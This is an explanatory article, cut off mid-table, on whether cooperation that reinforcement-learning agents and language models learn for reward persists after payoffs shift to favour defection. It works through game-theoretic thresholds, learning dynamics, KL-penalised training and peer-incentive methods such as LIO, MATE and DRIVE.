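# Does cooperation learned for reward survive when defection pays more?

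## What it means for learned cooperation to survive

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs, called agents, by trial and error. An agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that brought more reward more likely. Developers can use this to teach agents to cooperate, or to tell the truth, by rewarding them for it. Governments, employers and experimenters do much the same with people. But rewards end and circumstances change, and the agent may then earn more by defecting (choosing what benefits the individual at the others' expense) than by cooperating. The question is how much of the cooperation remains then.

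In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) studied the problem on a very small scale, with two learning programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After 4,000 rounds with no outside help, the probability of mutual cooperation was 0.004%. In separate runs, the researchers added a third program that observed the moves and gave bonuses and fines, and mutual cooperation reached 98.7%. When they switched that program off and let the players keep learning for another 4,000 rounds, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48%.

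Almost none of the learned cooperation survived, but this result covers only one game and one very simple kind of learner. The same experiment with slightly different payoffs gave the opposite result.

### Social dilemmas, greed and fear

Baumann and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma that is the same for both players. Here are its four payoffs from one player's side.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
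|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **You defect** | T = 4 | P = 1 |

A prisoner's dilemma is any game with payoffs T > R > P > S. T, the temptation, is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, and S, the sucker's payoff, is what that cooperator gets. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, and P is the punishment for mutual defection.

A player has two reasons to defect in this matrix. The first, which game theorists call greed, is that defecting earns 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, a gain of T − R. The second, fear, is that defecting protects the player if the other defects, earning 1 instead of 0, a gain of P − S. Both gains equal 1.

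A social dilemma need not involve both greed and fear. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) adopted a definition under which a two-player game is a social dilemma if mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S), and if there is greed, fear, or both. Chicken has greed without fear, because being exploited is still better than mutual defection. The Stag Hunt has only fear. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, and neither gains by deserting a partner who stays, but each risks being deserted. Lowering T from 4 to 2 in the matrix above turns it into a Stag Hunt.

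### Reward and policy

A reinforcement learner learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, each player's entire policy was one number, θ, and the player cooperated with probability e^θ / (1 + e^θ). Both players started with a 25% chance of cooperating. After every round, each player moved θ a small step in whichever direction raised its own expected payoff. This is naive multi-agent learning, in which each player treats the others as part of the environment and does not try to work out how they are learning.

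Most policies are far larger, which makes it harder to say whether one is cooperative. Leibo and colleagues trained agents in a game called Gathering, where two players collect apples and can also fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival from play. Hitting the rival earns nothing directly but leaves more apples for the shooter. No single move in this game is "defect", so the researchers measured how often a policy fired the beam, and counted it as cooperative below one threshold and defecting above another. They treat cooperation as a property of policies, and usually a matter of degree. Survival is then also a matter of degree, and whether a policy that has become less cooperative still counts as cooperative can depend on where the experimenter sets the threshold.

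### Withdrawn, reversed or rescaled

"The incentives changed" can mean at least three things, and results for one of them do not carry over to the others.

When an experimenter withdraws the reward, the game returns to its original payoffs, and whether defection then pays more depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma it does, because T is greater than R again once the bonuses and fines are gone. Withdrawal there is therefore also an incentive flip, a change after which defection pays the agent more than the cooperation it was rewarded for. Withdrawal in the Stag Hunt is not an incentive flip, because neither player can gain by abandoning mutual cooperation. Baumann and colleagues ran the same procedure on that game, and mutual cooperation stood at 99.6% after 4,000 rounds without payments, while pairs that had never received any ended at 0.004%. The payments had moved the players from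 one stable arrangement to a better one. The cooperation did persist, which is useful to anyone who can fund only a temporary subsidy, but this isn't evidence that the agents would resist temptation, since they faced none.

Reversing the payoffs is a harsher change than withdrawing a bonus. The experimenter puts the agent into a game that favors the opposite behavior, for instance by raising T in the Stag Hunt from 2 to 4, or by paying for false reports instead of true ones. After a withdrawal, the natural comparison is with an agent that played the same game throughout without the bonus, but after a reversal it is with an agent that starts the new game without having played the old one.

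Payoffs can also grow or shrink while their order stays the same. If every number in the matrix is multiplied by ten, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs in the same proportion. This change can be harmless on its own, but it can reverse the incentive to cooperate if a side payment does not grow with the game. Suppose a sponsor adds 2 points for each act of cooperation. In the original matrix, cooperating then earns 5 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, while defecting earns only 4 and 1. In the multiplied game, with the bonus still at 2, cooperating earns 32 against a cooperator and defecting earns 40.

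Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested this with peer incentives, which are rewards or penalties that learning agents give one another. They stretched, shrank and shifted the payoffs of four games during training. A scheme with a fixed incentive lost much of its cooperation in every case but one. A scheme that learns how large the incentive should be maintained cooperation in only one of the four games. Learners with no such scheme were unaffected, because the researchers standardized the returns before each update, which cancels out any change of scale. So when cooperation collapses after a rescaling, it is probably because of the size of the incentive relative to the game's payoffs, and the collapse is weak evidence of how deeply the agents had learned to cooperate.

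### Frozen tests and continued learning

There are also two ways to observe an agent after the change. The first is to stop the learning and watch what the finished policy does under the new incentives. This frozen test measures generalization. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a strict form in which the agent gets no practice in the new setting, and calls it "task generalisation" if only the reward function differs from training. The second is to let the agent keep learning from the new payoffs, which measures how long the old behavior lasts. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents such continual learning as the most sensible way to relax the no-practice rule, on the expectation that future systems will keep meeting new conditions after release.

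Both tests can mislead. A frozen test is informative only if the agent can perceive that the incentives have changed. The players in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues could not, because their policy was a single number with no input that depended on the payoffs. Had the experimenters frozen them when the payments stopped, they would have kept cooperating at nearly 99% indefinitely, and the result would have been meaningless. If learning continues, the outcome after enough rounds may reflect the new game more than the agent's history. The history can affect how quickly the agent reaches that outcome, but a single reading at the end of a run, like the 0.48% after 4,000 rounds, does not show whether cooperation collapsed at once or lasted for most of the run.

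Developers can fix a language model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so that in one sense it no longer learns. But the model still reads the text it is given, which may include a record of earlier rounds and their rewards. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that language model agents largely kept up a rewarded behavior after the reward stopped, but dropped it once the experimenter erased their memory of the earlier rounds. A test meant to exclude further learning therefore has to specify what the model could remember as well as whether its weights changed.

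### After the reward ends

After a reward stops, behavior can return to the level it would have had without the reward, stay above that level, or fall below it. Staying above it is carry-over (economists usually say spillover). The usual explanation for a drop below that level is crowding out, in which an outside reward weakens a person's own motive, but the drop does not by itself prove that the motive changed.

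All three are defined relative to a level "it would have had anyway", which nobody can observe in the group that got the reward. A study therefore needs an untreated baseline, a similar group that plays the same game for the same length of time but never receives the reward.

An experiment by Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, illustrates this need. In each of 30 rounds, each member of a four-person group received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group gained. In some groups, players could pay to reward one another, but only in the first 15 rounds.

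Those groups gave 12.8 tokens on average while rewards were available and 7.5 afterwards. Groups that never had rewards also gave less over time, falling from 9.9 tokens in the first five rounds to an average of 3.0 over the last 15. Compared with that baseline, a good deal of cooperation carried over after the rewards ended, despite the drop.

In the five rounds just after the rewards stopped, however, the formerly rewarded groups gave 9.8 tokens, almost exactly what the untreated groups gave in their first five. People tend to begin this game generously and then give less, so the end of the rewards may simply have felt like the start of a new game. Lefebvre and Stenger acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, because the untreated groups had no break at round 15. A good baseline should use groups that have the same interruption but no reward.

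Measuring cooperation before the incentive begins helps, but it does not replace a control group. Nakagawa, Lefebvre and Stenger (2022), in *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference*, began a similar game with a phase without incentives and saw contributions drop suddenly when players could no longer fine one another. A before-and-after comparison shows this drop, but it cannot separate the incentive's effect from drift that would have happened anyway. Drift also occurs outside the laboratory. Meier (2007), in *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?*, had an anonymous donor top up the gifts of randomly chosen Zurich students who gave to both of two university funds. In the semester of the offer, the share of these students giving to both funds rose by 1.7 percentage points. Among the other students it fell by 2.7, so the offer's effect was about 4.4 percentage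 points. The control group was needed again after the offer ended, when giving among the students who had received it fell slightly below giving among those who had not. This gap faded after a semester.

Evidence of this quality is scarce even for people. In *What Happens When Payments End?* (2024), Winkler-Schor and Brauer reviewed programs that pay people to exercise, study or protect forests. Most programs are never evaluated, and most evaluations stop before the payments end. They looked for studies with a baseline or control group, a measurement more than three months after the last payment, and a comparison of no incentive, incentive alone and incentive plus something else. They found only a handful and had to loosen the criteria, accepting follow-ups as short as two weeks. In later follow-ups, people had mostly gone back to their old behavior.

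For language models, the obvious untreated baseline is the model before the training in question. *Coopshift* (2026) compares seven families of models at three stages: after pretraining on text, after training on demonstrations, and after further training on preferences or rewards. When shown forty past rounds, models at the later stages cooperated less on average than pretrained models in each of six two-choice games. This is a proper before-and-after comparison of training as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding cooperation, because such training teaches a model many things at once.

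A complete test would reward a language model for cooperating, then change the payoffs so that defection pays more. It would measure the model's cooperation both with its weights frozen and as it keeps learning, and compare the results with those of a copy that was never rewarded for cooperating. No published study appears to do all of this, though existing experiments each cover a part.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

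Psychologists and machine learning researchers use the term "intrinsic motivation" differently. In psychology, it means doing something for the satisfaction of doing it rather than for a separate result. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites this definition, then describes how its own field turned the idea into a special reward signal. A motive can come from inside an agent and still be extrinsic. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) classes hunger as extrinsic because a hungry agent looks for food to get the food.

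In reinforcement learning an intrinsic reward is a term that the designer adds to the payoffs of the environment, commonly as a weighted sum, as *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Often the term encourages exploration, but it can also favor cooperation. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) it is the payoff an agent would get against a partner with the same reputation as itself, and the agent's total reward is

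β × (payoff from the game) + (1 − β) × (intrinsic reward),

with β between 0 and 1.

In a simplified version on the matrix above, let the intrinsic reward be what a player would earn if the other made the same choice, so 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and set β to one half. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 3 in total and defecting earns 2.5. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 1. The agent cooperates because its total reward favors cooperation, just as it would with an external bonus. If the designer deletes the term and the agent goes back to defecting, the agent has lost a reward. This differs from crowding out, in which a motive that existed before the reward is weaker after it.

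## What a reward learner does when cooperation stops paying

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection always earns more than cooperation. If the players expect to meet again, cooperation can earn more overall, because a partner who retaliates reduces the defector's later rewards. A higher temptation to defect therefore doesn't always make defection the better choice. If cooperation still earns more overall, an agent that keeps cooperating is still maximizing its reward.

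### How much future cooperation needs

Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another one, and that both players use a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating earns R in every round that takes place, for an expected total of

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects earns T once. The partner then defects for good, and the best reply is to defect as well, since P is greater than S. That path is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

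R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round.

With T = 5, R = 4 and P = 1, payoffs that researchers have also used with people, the threshold for δ is 0.25. Raising T to 6 moves it to 0.4. If δ is 0.3, this increase is an incentive flip, because cooperating is worth about 5.7 points while the value of defecting rises from about 5.4 to 6.4. If δ is 0.5, cooperating is still worth more after the increase, at 8 points compared with 7 for defecting.

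The threshold applies to any agent that maximizes its own payoffs, including a language model trained to do so, but only if its partner can retaliate. The players in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues could not react to each other's last move, so repetition gave them no reason to cooperate. Learners may not find cooperation even when δ is above the threshold, because two players who always defect have no reason to change at any δ, since neither gains by cooperating alone.

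### Which strategies learners can sustain

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out what happens to such thresholds when the players are reinforcement learners. They mostly studied Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally picks at random to explore. Each round of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ. This factor plays the same role as δ in the calculations above, but it is a setting of the learner rather than part of the game, so a developer can remove the incentive to cooperate by lowering γ, without changing the payoffs.

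Their basic game is the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up c and the partner gains a larger benefit b. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c and P = 0, so the grim trigger threshold becomes c/b. The table gives their conditions for cooperation to be stable, meaning that learners who deviate slightly from the strategy return to it. All the conditions assume that exploration is rare. The examples use c = 1 and the other payoffs from the researchers' simulations.

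| What supports cooperation | Strategy | Stable if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the last round | Grim trigger | γ > c/b | b = 5: γ > 0.20 |
| Memory of the last round | Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | b = 5: γ > 0.25 |
| Reputation, seen with probability q | Cooperate only with partners in good standing | γq > c/b | b = 5, q = 0.9: γ > 0.22 |
| An environment that defection degrades | Cooperate in both the good state A and the bad state B | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) | b_A = 5, b_B = 2: γ > 0.33 |
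| The same, in groups of k | Cooperate in both states | k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B) | r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2, γ = 0.999: k up to 4 |

Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after both players made the same choice and defects after they made different ones. A single defection against it leads to one round of mutual defection and then a return to cooperation. The defector gains c at once and loses b − c a round later, which gives the condition in the table. Because this punishment is milder, sustaining cooperation requires a more patient learner and a larger benefit. If b falls from 5 to 2, the condition becomes γ > 1, which no discount factor satisfies, although both players would still be better off cooperating.

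In the last row, each contribution to a group project is multiplied by r_A or r_B, depending on the state, and shared among all k members. The condition also requires γ(r_A − r_B) to be at least 1. In the rows with a changing environment, cooperation can also lose its advantage when the bad state improves. If the benefit of cooperation stays at 5 in the good state but b_B, its benefit in the bad state, rises from 2 to 4.5, defection reduces future rewards so little that cooperating in both states is no longer stable at any γ.

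Unconditional cooperation is never stable in the repeated donation game, because the other player can defect without retaliation. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is also unstable. The best reply to it is unconditional cooperation if γ is above c/b and unconditional defection if γ is below, so a learner facing tit-for-tat drifts away from playing tit-for-tat itself.

When agents explore by choosing randomly 10% of the time, with b = 5 and c = 1, grim trigger is stable only for γ between about 0.23 and 0.89. A more patient learner does better by cooperating after a breakdown, because its partner may happen to cooperate in the same round and restore cooperation, so it no longer carries out the punishment that kept both cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift does not have this upper limit, and agents that began by defecting learned it in simulations with γ = 0.999.

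Restoring the old payoffs need not restore cooperation, because always defecting is stable in the repeated donation game whatever γ is. Geng and colleagues found that learners can still escape constant defection through chance variation in their experience, and they escape sooner when each update uses fewer rounds.

They also found cooperation that no incentive supports. In a donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and no memory of earlier rounds, two identical Q-learners that explore 1% of the time can keep cooperating almost all the time, although each would earn more by defecting. They seldom try defection, so their estimate of its value changes slowly. When both switch to it, its estimated value drops quickly and they switch back. This requires an exploration rate below 1 − √(c/b), about 0.29 here, and learners that start out optimistic enough about cooperation. A temporary bonus could plausibly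 leave learners in that state, and their cooperation would then outlast the bonus, but only because they had not explored enough to discover what defection earns. The researchers did not test this, and their analysis assumes that the two learners' estimates stay identical.

### When patience favors defection

Giving more weight to future rewards does not help cooperation in every game. In Gathering, the apple game described earlier, Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a higher discount factor fired at their rivals more. An attack takes time now but brings more apples later, and patient agents value those later apples more. The threshold for δ describes the opposite case, in which defecting brings an immediate gain and a later loss.

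The 2017 experiments are also an early demonstration that a single learning rule can produce peaceful or aggressive agents depending on resources. The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a player who had been hit stayed out of the game, then trained agents for 40 million steps. Agents fired often when apples were scarce and much less when they were plentiful. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents did not learn to attack, because one player could not have collected them all. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

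But Leibo and colleagues trained separate agents at each level of scarcity, so their experiment shows what agents learn at each level but not what a peaceful agent does when apples run short. They also played finished policies against one another at different levels of scarcity, which is close to a test of frozen policies. They used those matches to estimate the payoffs T, R, P and S, and did not report whether the peaceful policies stayed peaceful.

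### How slowly a learner unlearns

When defection does pay more, an agent that keeps learning moves toward it, at a speed that depends heavily on where it starts. Take the one-number policy again, with p = e^θ / (1 + e^θ) as the probability of cooperating. Let cooperating earn 1 less than defecting, as it does in the matrix that Baumann and colleagues used, whatever the partner does. The expected payoff is then a constant minus p, and its gradient with respect to θ is

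−p(1 − p).

The gradient is −0.25 at p = 0.5, −0.09 at p = 0.9, and about −0.01 at p = 0.99. When the learner is almost certain to cooperate, a small change in θ hardly alters its behavior or its payoff, so the gradient barely changes θ.

If θ follows this gradient continuously, dθ/dt = −p(1 − p). Since 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + e^θ + e^(−θ), integrating from θ = 0 up to the starting value gives the time needed to fall to p = 0.5:

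t = 2 ln(o) + o − 1/o,

where o = p/(1 − p) is the starting odds of cooperation.

| Starting probability of cooperating | Odds | Time to fall to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | about 13 |
| 0.99 | 99 | about 108 |
| 0.999 | 999 | about 1,013 |

With a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 updates, so the learner that starts at 0.99 needs about 10,800.

Cooperation persists here because the learner is slow to change any near-certain behavior, not because it prefers cooperation. It moves toward defection from the first update. An agent that cooperates 1% of the time takes the same 108 units to reach 50% after cooperation gains an advantage of 1.

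The calculation also suggests how cooperation fell in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues once the payments stopped. If the two players always had equal probabilities of cooperating, that probability fell from about 0.993 to about 0.07. Under the gradient rule, it would have stayed above 0.5 for roughly nine tenths of the time this took. Cooperation would have looked robust for most of the run, so an experimenter who stopped halfway could have wrongly concluded that it would last.

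How long the behavior lasts also depends on the learning rule. The rule above is a simple case of policy gradient, a family that includes common methods for training language models. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares this rule with Hedge, which adds up the past payoffs of every action and favors the actions with the highest totals. In the example above, Hedge moves θ by the full payoff difference, whatever the value of p. As a result, p takes only about 2.2 units to fall to 0.5 from 0.9, and about 4.6 from 0.99.

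Hennes and colleagues also changed the rewards during training without resetting the policies. In two small versions of poker and the bidding game Goofspiel, they reversed the sign of every reward about every 330,000 learning steps. A modified policy gradient without the extra factor of p approached equilibrium faster than the standard one. These are games of pure conflict, so there was no cooperation to preserve, but the experiment is relevant here because it completely reversed the payoffs.

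Hedge still depends on past payoffs, though. If it starts at even odds and cooperation pays 1 more than defection for 1,000 rounds, defection must then pay 1 more for another 1,000 rounds to bring the odds back to even. The one-number policy gradient also takes as long to return to even odds as it took to leave them, because it retraces its path, but Hedge reaches a more extreme probability in the same time. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) shows this lag in rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that change every 3,000 iterations. Hedge and a related rule slowed down sharply after each change because their accumulated values still reflected the old game, while a rule without that accumulation adjusted quickly. Comparing how long two agents keep cooperating therefore means little unless they have had the same amount of training under the same rule.

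The slowdown can also occur inside a language model. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyzed a model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies. Reinforcement learning changes each policy's weight in proportion to its current weight multiplied by how far its reward is above or below the average. With two policies, this again gives the factor p(1 − p).

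They then built such a mixture by training a small language model to answer half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions were identical under both labels. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, so the reward had selected Alice's whole policy, including her refusal of B questions, which the reinforcement learning did not cover.

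Something similar could happen with cooperation. A policy that always cooperates and one that cooperates only when doing so earns more reward will score the same as long as cooperation earns more, so the reward doesn't distinguish them. In the analysis by Barzdukas and colleagues, when two policies tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger initial weight grows relative to the other. If the incentives then flip and the model is tested without further training, the result may depend on the model's inclinations before training. This is only a possibility for cooperative models, because the researchers did not study social dilemmas and designed their mixture to fail in this way.

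### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The training objective becomes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximizes this objective:

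π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β).

The optimal policy multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor that grows with the action's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that this policy is unique when there are finitely many actions. With two actions, training multiplies the reference odds of cooperating by e^(advantage/β), where the advantage is the reward for cooperating minus the reward for defecting.

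Suppose the reference model cooperates 65% of the time, which is odds of 1.86, and β = 1.

| Reference model's cooperation | Advantage of cooperating | Cooperation at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (original) | +2 | 0.93 |
| 0.65 (original) | −2 | 0.20 |
| 0.93 (reset to the trained model) | −2 | 0.65 |

If the developer keeps the original reference, the optimum doesn't depend on past rewards. Once defection earns more reward, a model that earlier training had brought to 93% cooperation ends at 20%, the same as a copy never rewarded for cooperating. The remaining 20% comes from the original model and the penalty for departing from it. At first, the penalty speeds up the unlearning. At 93% cooperation, it pushes cooperation down as strongly as the new payoffs do, so the initial push is twice what the payoffs alone would give.

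If the developer first resets the reference to the trained model, the same reversal lowers cooperation only to 65%. The earlier reward has a lasting effect of 45 percentage points compared with the copy, because the reset stored it in the reference. A second reset followed by another round at −2 would remove this effect and lower cooperation to 20%. With a reset after every stage, the advantages from all stages add up in the log odds, much as payoffs add up in Hedge. A model that still cooperates after a payoff reversal may therefore do so because of the choice of reference, so the result means little unless the experimenter reports that choice.

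Resets of this kind are a real training method. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show that if the reward stays the same, training through several resets has the same optimum as training once with β divided by the number of stages. On a summarization task, however, no weaker penalty did as well as resetting, which the researchers attribute to the path that training takes through the network's parameters. The percentages above therefore assume that training reaches the optimum, and a real model may stop well short of it.

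Ackermann and colleagues also note that some developers have recently dropped the penalty for tasks that a rule can score. Nothing then keeps the model close to its reference, and if cooperation kept earning less than defection, the simple learner above would eventually stop cooperating almost entirely. How long that takes depends on how close its probability of cooperating had come to 1.

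## Paying agents to cooperate, and what happens when the payoffs change

A learner that maximizes its own reward stops cooperating once defection yields more reward, though sometimes slowly. Designers can prevent this by changing the learner's reward so that cooperation yields more, even though the underlying game still favors defection. Four methods do this, and they differ greatly in how well they work when the game's payoffs change.

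A prisoner's dilemma with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3 shows the differences. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) both equal 1.

### Penalties for inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, penalized agents for earning more or less than others. They adapted a formula that economists use to model people. With two players, a player's reward r becomes

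r − α × (how far the player is behind) − β × (how far the player is ahead).

The researchers loosely compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. The agents don't transfer rewards to each other, so this is an intrinsic reward in the machine learning sense. In longer games, where players earn rewards at different times, the formula compares running totals that give older rewards less weight.

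In the example, a defector who exploits a cooperator finishes T − S = 3 points ahead. The guilt term removes greed once β exceeds (T − R)/(T − S), or one third here. The envy term makes being exploited worse, so it can only add to fear. Inequity aversion can therefore turn this game into a Stag Hunt at best, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma, because greed falls only from 1 to 0.85 and fear rises from 1 to 16.

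The researchers tested each term separately in longer games, where it can have effects that the matrix does not capture. In Harvest, five agents pick apples, which grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never grow back where agents have picked them all. Agents can fine one another, and envious agents fined those who took too much. One envious agent was enough to improve the group's result. In Cleanup, some agents must leave the apples to clear waste from the water supply. Envy did not help in this game, but guilt did if enough agents had it. Guilt did not depend on fines. It penalized free riders right away, while the harm to the group from neglected cleaning took longer to appear.

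### Incentives that agents learn to give

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) built agents that reward each other and learn how much reward to give. Each agent in their method, LIO, has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs a reward for each of those agents.

In each training cycle, the agents play an episode and add the incentives they receive to their game rewards. They then update their policies and play a second episode. Each agent adjusts its incentive function in the direction that would have raised its own game reward in the second episode. LIO finds this direction by calculating how the incentive changed the recipient's policy update and how that update changed the giver's reward. This makes LIO a form of opponent shaping, which is training that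 accounts for how an agent's actions change what the others learn.

Let η_C be the payment an agent receives for cooperating and η_D the payment for defecting. Cooperating earns more, whatever the other player does, if η_C − η_D is greater than both T − R and P − S, which each equal 1 in the example. The paying agent has good reason to pay this much, because its partner's cooperation raises its own payoff by 2, from −3 to −1 if it cooperates and from −2 to 0 if it defects. Yang and colleagues proved that exact gradient updates raise η_C and lower η_D until two LIO agents both cooperate. In 20 runs with estimated gradients, the agents came close to full cooperation.

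In this game, Yang and colleagues let each agent give away as much as 3 units of reward per move without reducing its own. The payments also did not guarantee fairness. When the researchers paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner that could not pay, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate and defected itself.

### Fixed tokens

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), in which agents exchange payments of a fixed size, x, in two steps. After each move, an agent checks whether its reward and prospects are at least as good as it expected. If they are, it sends its neighbors a token worth x. Each neighbor adds the token to its own reward, makes the same check, and replies with +x if it is satisfied or −x if it is not.

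If both players cooperate, each gains x from the other's token and x from the reply, for a total of R + 2x. If only one cooperates, the defector sends a token, and the cooperator keeps it but replies with −x. The defector ends with T − x and the cooperator with S + x. Mutual defection still pays P. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting in both cases if

R + 2x ≥ T − x and S + x ≥ P,

which means that

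x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}.

The two bounds here are 1 and 1/3, so x = 1 is just enough. With that token, cooperating and defecting both earn −2 against a defector. Because the token is a fixed bonus, it does not grow with the game's payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten raises the minimum to 10, so a token of 1 is no longer enough.

A change in a single payoff can also make the token ineffective. If T alone rises above 2, exploiting a cooperator earns more than the 1 each player gets from mutual cooperation. But once T exceeds 1, the players would earn more in total by taking turns exploiting each other. Lowering S to −4 instead avoids this complication. Mutual cooperation is still best for the pair, but cooperating against a defector now earns −3, while defecting earns −2.

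The formula gives only a minimum, and larger tokens cause other problems. Phan and colleagues tried token values from 0.25 to 4 in Coin, a game in which an agent earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is another agent's color, that other agent loses 2. With four agents, a token of 1 worked best. With smaller tokens, agents still took one another's coins. With larger ones, a single agent often "bribed" the rest to move away and then collected the coins alone. In a version of Harvest with 12 agents, a token of 4 made it more profitable for many agents to reward each other for doing nothing than to pick apples.

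Later methods, including *MEDIATE* (2024), are designed to avoid choosing the token by hand in advance. In *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*, Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026) let agents share signals of whether their situations are improving and penalize themselves for inequality. Their method learned faster than MATE in a four-agent environment.

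### Exchanged reward differences

Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a method that doesn't require choosing a token. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbors. Each neighbor subtracts that number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbor subtracts it from its own. If an agent has several neighbors, only the lowest difference counts.

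Suppose a defector earns 0 by repeatedly exploiting a cooperator, whose average reward has fallen to −3. The difference is −3 − 0 = −3. The defector's reward becomes 0 − 3 = −3 and the cooperator's becomes −3 + 3 = 0, so they swap T and S. When both make the same choice, their rewards are equal and don't change. Cooperating now earns R against a cooperator and T against a defector, while defecting earns S and P. Since R > S and T > P in every prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is dominant, meaning it earns more whatever the other player does. Multiplying the payoffs by ten or raising T to 3 does not change this.

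The full swap occurs only if the exploitation has lasted long enough to pull down the victim's average. After a long period of mutual cooperation, that average is still about −1, so an agent that defects once loses only about 1 and ends with about −1, the same as if it had cooperated. Altmann and colleagues used an average so that one unlucky round would not trigger a large transfer.

The argument that cooperation is dominant under DRIVE also does not depend on R > P. If P rose to −0.5, both players would do better if they both defected than if they both cooperated, but cooperation would still be dominant, so DRIVE would keep them in the worse outcome.

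The table gives one player's altered payoffs in the original example. It uses α = 5 and β = 0.05 for inequity aversion, η_C = 1.5 and η_D = 0 for LIO, and x = 1 for MATE. The DRIVE row assumes sustained exploitation.

| Method | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only this player defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | R = −1 | S = −3 | T = 0 | P = −2 |
| Inequity aversion | R = −1 | S − α(T − S) = −18 | T − β(T − S) = −0.15 | P = −2 |
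| LIO | R + η_C = 0.5 | S + η_C = −1.5 | T + η_D = 0 | P + η_D = −2 |
| MATE | R + 2x = 1 | S + x = −2 | T − x = −1 | P = −2 |
| DRIVE | R = −1 | T = 0 | S = −3 | P = −2 |

### Changing the payoffs during training

Altmann and colleagues compared these methods in four games: the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, Coin with two agents, Coin with four agents, and Harvest with 12 agents. They ran each method 20 times, and each run lasted 4,000 epochs of ten episodes. They measured cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by how often both players cooperated, in Coin by the share of coins that agents collected in their own color, and in Harvest by how late in an episode agents were still finding apples.

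With constant payoffs, DRIVE had no clear advantage over MATE. The two led in both versions of Coin and in Harvest, where MATE was slightly ahead. The researchers then multiplied every payoff by a number that changed from epoch to epoch.

| Schedule | Multiplier at epoch m | Effect on the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | 1 + 0.001m | Grow to five times their size |
| Exponential decay | e^(−0.001m) | Shrink to about 2% |
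| Steps | 10 + one for every 1,000 epochs completed | Start at ten times their size and keep growing |
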